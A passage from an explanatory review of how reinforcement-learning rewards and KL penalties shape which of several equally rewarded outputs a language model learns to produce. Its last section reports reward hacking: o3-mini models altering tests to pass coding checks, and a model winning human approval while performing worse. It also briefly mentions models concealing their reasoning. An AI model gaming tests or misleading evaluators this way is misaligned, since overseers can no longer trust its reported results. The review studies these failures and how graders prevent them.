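The argument needs qualifying because Xu's theorems assume a discount factor below 1, which makes an answer after 1,000 tokens worth more than the same answer after 2,000. Short and long routes tie exactly only without discounting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) avoids the problem by treating the whole output as a single choice.

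All correct texts tie for a perfect maximiser because it can produce any of them without error. A real model makes errors, and one method may succeed more often than another. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and 500 extra tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%, the longer method's expected reward is 0.05 higher. A length penalty of 0.0003 per token subtracts 0.15 for those extra tokens, so it ranks the less accurate method higher instead of just breaking a tie.

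### Xu's evidence

Xu ran one set of experiments and reinterpreted several by other groups. The new experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images. Training used prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each type. Xu trained three models:

| Model | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
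|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | all |
| 2 | slightly modified | all |
| 3 | original | about 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that each change caused large shifts on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data.

This is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly. Xu did not measure the modification as a change in reward, so it is unclear whether it was small in the sense of the theorem. With one model per condition, ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of the differences. Xu also did not establish that the outputs were tied under the original rewards. The training included a penalty for departing from the starting model, which rules out a true jump, although the penalty's weight of 0.001 was low enough to allow very steep changes.

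Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason by rewarding correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of responses that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu attributes the fall to the lack of a reward for obeying the constraints. A tie in reward between obeying and ignoring them could explain it, but if a constraint such as a length limit makes correct answers less likely, ignoring it earns a strictly higher expected reward.

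Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed a requested length. Their models learned to control the length and still outperformed a baseline with a hard limit. Xu presents the deduction as a tie-breaker, but missing the target by more than 3,333 tokens subtracts more reward than a correct answer adds. The deduction is a pure tie-breaker only among responses that are equally likely to be correct.

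Xu also cites experiments by Liang and colleagues (2025) in which changing the mixture of training data caused large shifts in performance, but calls this evidence suggestive because nobody knows how much the change altered the effective reward. Xu uses the theory to interpret cases in which models conceal their reasoning, too, and acknowledges that the framework as a whole lacks systematic empirical validation.

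### How the starting model breaks ties

Reinforcement learning usually begins with a model that already writes fluent text, and many designers penalise departures from it. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities π are from the starting model's probabilities π₀. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

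−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π₀(a).

A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with temperature β plus an extra reward of β log π₀(a) for actions the starting model already favoured. If the whole output y is a single choice with reward r(y), the only optimal policy gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. In an example from Dymetman, the starting model produces three correct outputs with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong outputs the rest of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Without the penalty, any mixture of the three would be optimal, including one that always gives the same output.

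The penalty thus breaks ties in favour of what the starting model already tended to produce, whether or not the designer wants it. Suppose only 1% of the starting model's correct outputs use the format the designer wants. Raising that share to 99% requires a format bonus of at least 9.2β, which is 0.0092 when β = 0.001 but 0.92 when β = 0.1, almost as much as the reward for a correct answer. Any positive bonus makes the format strictly better under the reward alone, but the penalty determines how large the bonus must be to change behaviour this much.

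The KL penalty can also favour an unintended change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, where a model earns a reward if its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Because the penalty applies to every token, the model can earn more reward with the smallest penalty by keeping its reasoning the same and changing only the final answer to the majority one.

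These formulas describe the optimum, which a real model may be unable to represent or reach. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and gets a reward of 1 if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model generates the third token based only on the second, so it cannot reliably match the first unless it restricts which sequences it generates.

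With β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The ideal policy would give the six other correct sequences about 49% of the probability. Even a version of the model that could represent the ideal policy collapsed at low β when Dymetman trained it by small steps from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every action keeps a positive probability. This guarantee is very weak because the collapsed toy model also gives every sequence a tiny probability.

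### What trained models do

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine how models choose among solutions that earn the same reward. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 8,000 problems using six training methods and a reward that depended only on the final answer. They grouped the valid correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is 1 if a model always uses the same strategy and higher if it uses many about equally often.

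The effective number of strategies per problem fell in every case Yu and colleagues could report. The trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the starting value, which suggests that training narrowed the choice without reducing it to one arbitrary strategy. But this interpretation depends on the starting value. If the starting model had an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, a complete collapse to one would still count as 83% retention. Yu and colleagues also ran each method only once.

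For the smaller model, the method with the lowest retention raised accuracy on one benchmark from 48.6% to 61.0% when the model gave its single most likely answer. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. How the model breaks ties therefore matters to a designer who relies on many varied attempts, though it may not matter to one who needs only one correct answer.

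Other experiments show that strategies that appear tied often differ in success rate. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could reason in several styles and trained them on two types of problem, mixed 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. After training, the models used one style at a rate that closely matched the share of problems it suited. They were using that style where it worked best, so its win only seemed to be due to chance.

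*Echo Chamber* (2025) studied small models whose pretraining data contained solutions in different formats. Reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominant, usually the most accurate one, even if it was rarer at the start. But doubling the amount of one competing dataset made the model settle on that dataset's format instead and end up less accurate. The reward strictly favoured the better format, so the model failed to reach the optimum rather than choosing between tied formats.

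Training can also leave a model with a mixture of response styles. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked these styles during training. One style disappeared abruptly between steps 20 and 40, while its measured advantage (how much better than average its responses scored) was changing sharply. In another run, a short style still made up about 20% of responses after training had stabilised, and a style from before fine-tuning came back after 100 steps.

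The starting model affects the result even when rewards are not tied. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that the same training objective produces different behaviour in models that were pretrained differently. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that training pushes success rates on individual tasks towards 0 or 1 and can strengthen wrong approaches that the starting model already preferred. A perfect maximiser would abandon those approaches because they earn less reward.

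A more direct test of Xu's account would begin with two formats in which a model succeeds equally often. Researchers could train many copies of the model on the same reward, check whether the copies end up using different formats, and then measure how large a bonus makes them all use the same one.

### Rewards that prefer the wrong behaviour

Many of the failures Xu discusses can occur without tied rewards. In one case, researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed. Attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. If altering a test always works and an honest solution passes 60% of the time, cheating has an expected reward 0.4 higher. A bonus of 0.01 for honest work would break a tie but would not close this gap. A stronger grader that penalised the tampering prevented it.

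Human judgement can create the same problem. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose results Xu also reviews, trained a model on human preferences and found that evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. A reward model that scores a persuasive wrong answer above an honest correct one makes the wrong behaviour the only preferred one.

Regularisation does not correct such a preference either. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a checker that makes mistakes. With a KL penalty, the share of bad outputs settles at a single stable level, strictly between 0 and 1. That level is close to 1 if the checker's errors favour bad outputs and the penalty is weak.

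If a reward ranks an unintended behaviour first, adding a margin only makes the agent follow that behaviour more reliably. For the o3-mini models, the remedy was to change what the grader measured. A margin becomes useful once the reward ranks the intended behaviour first.
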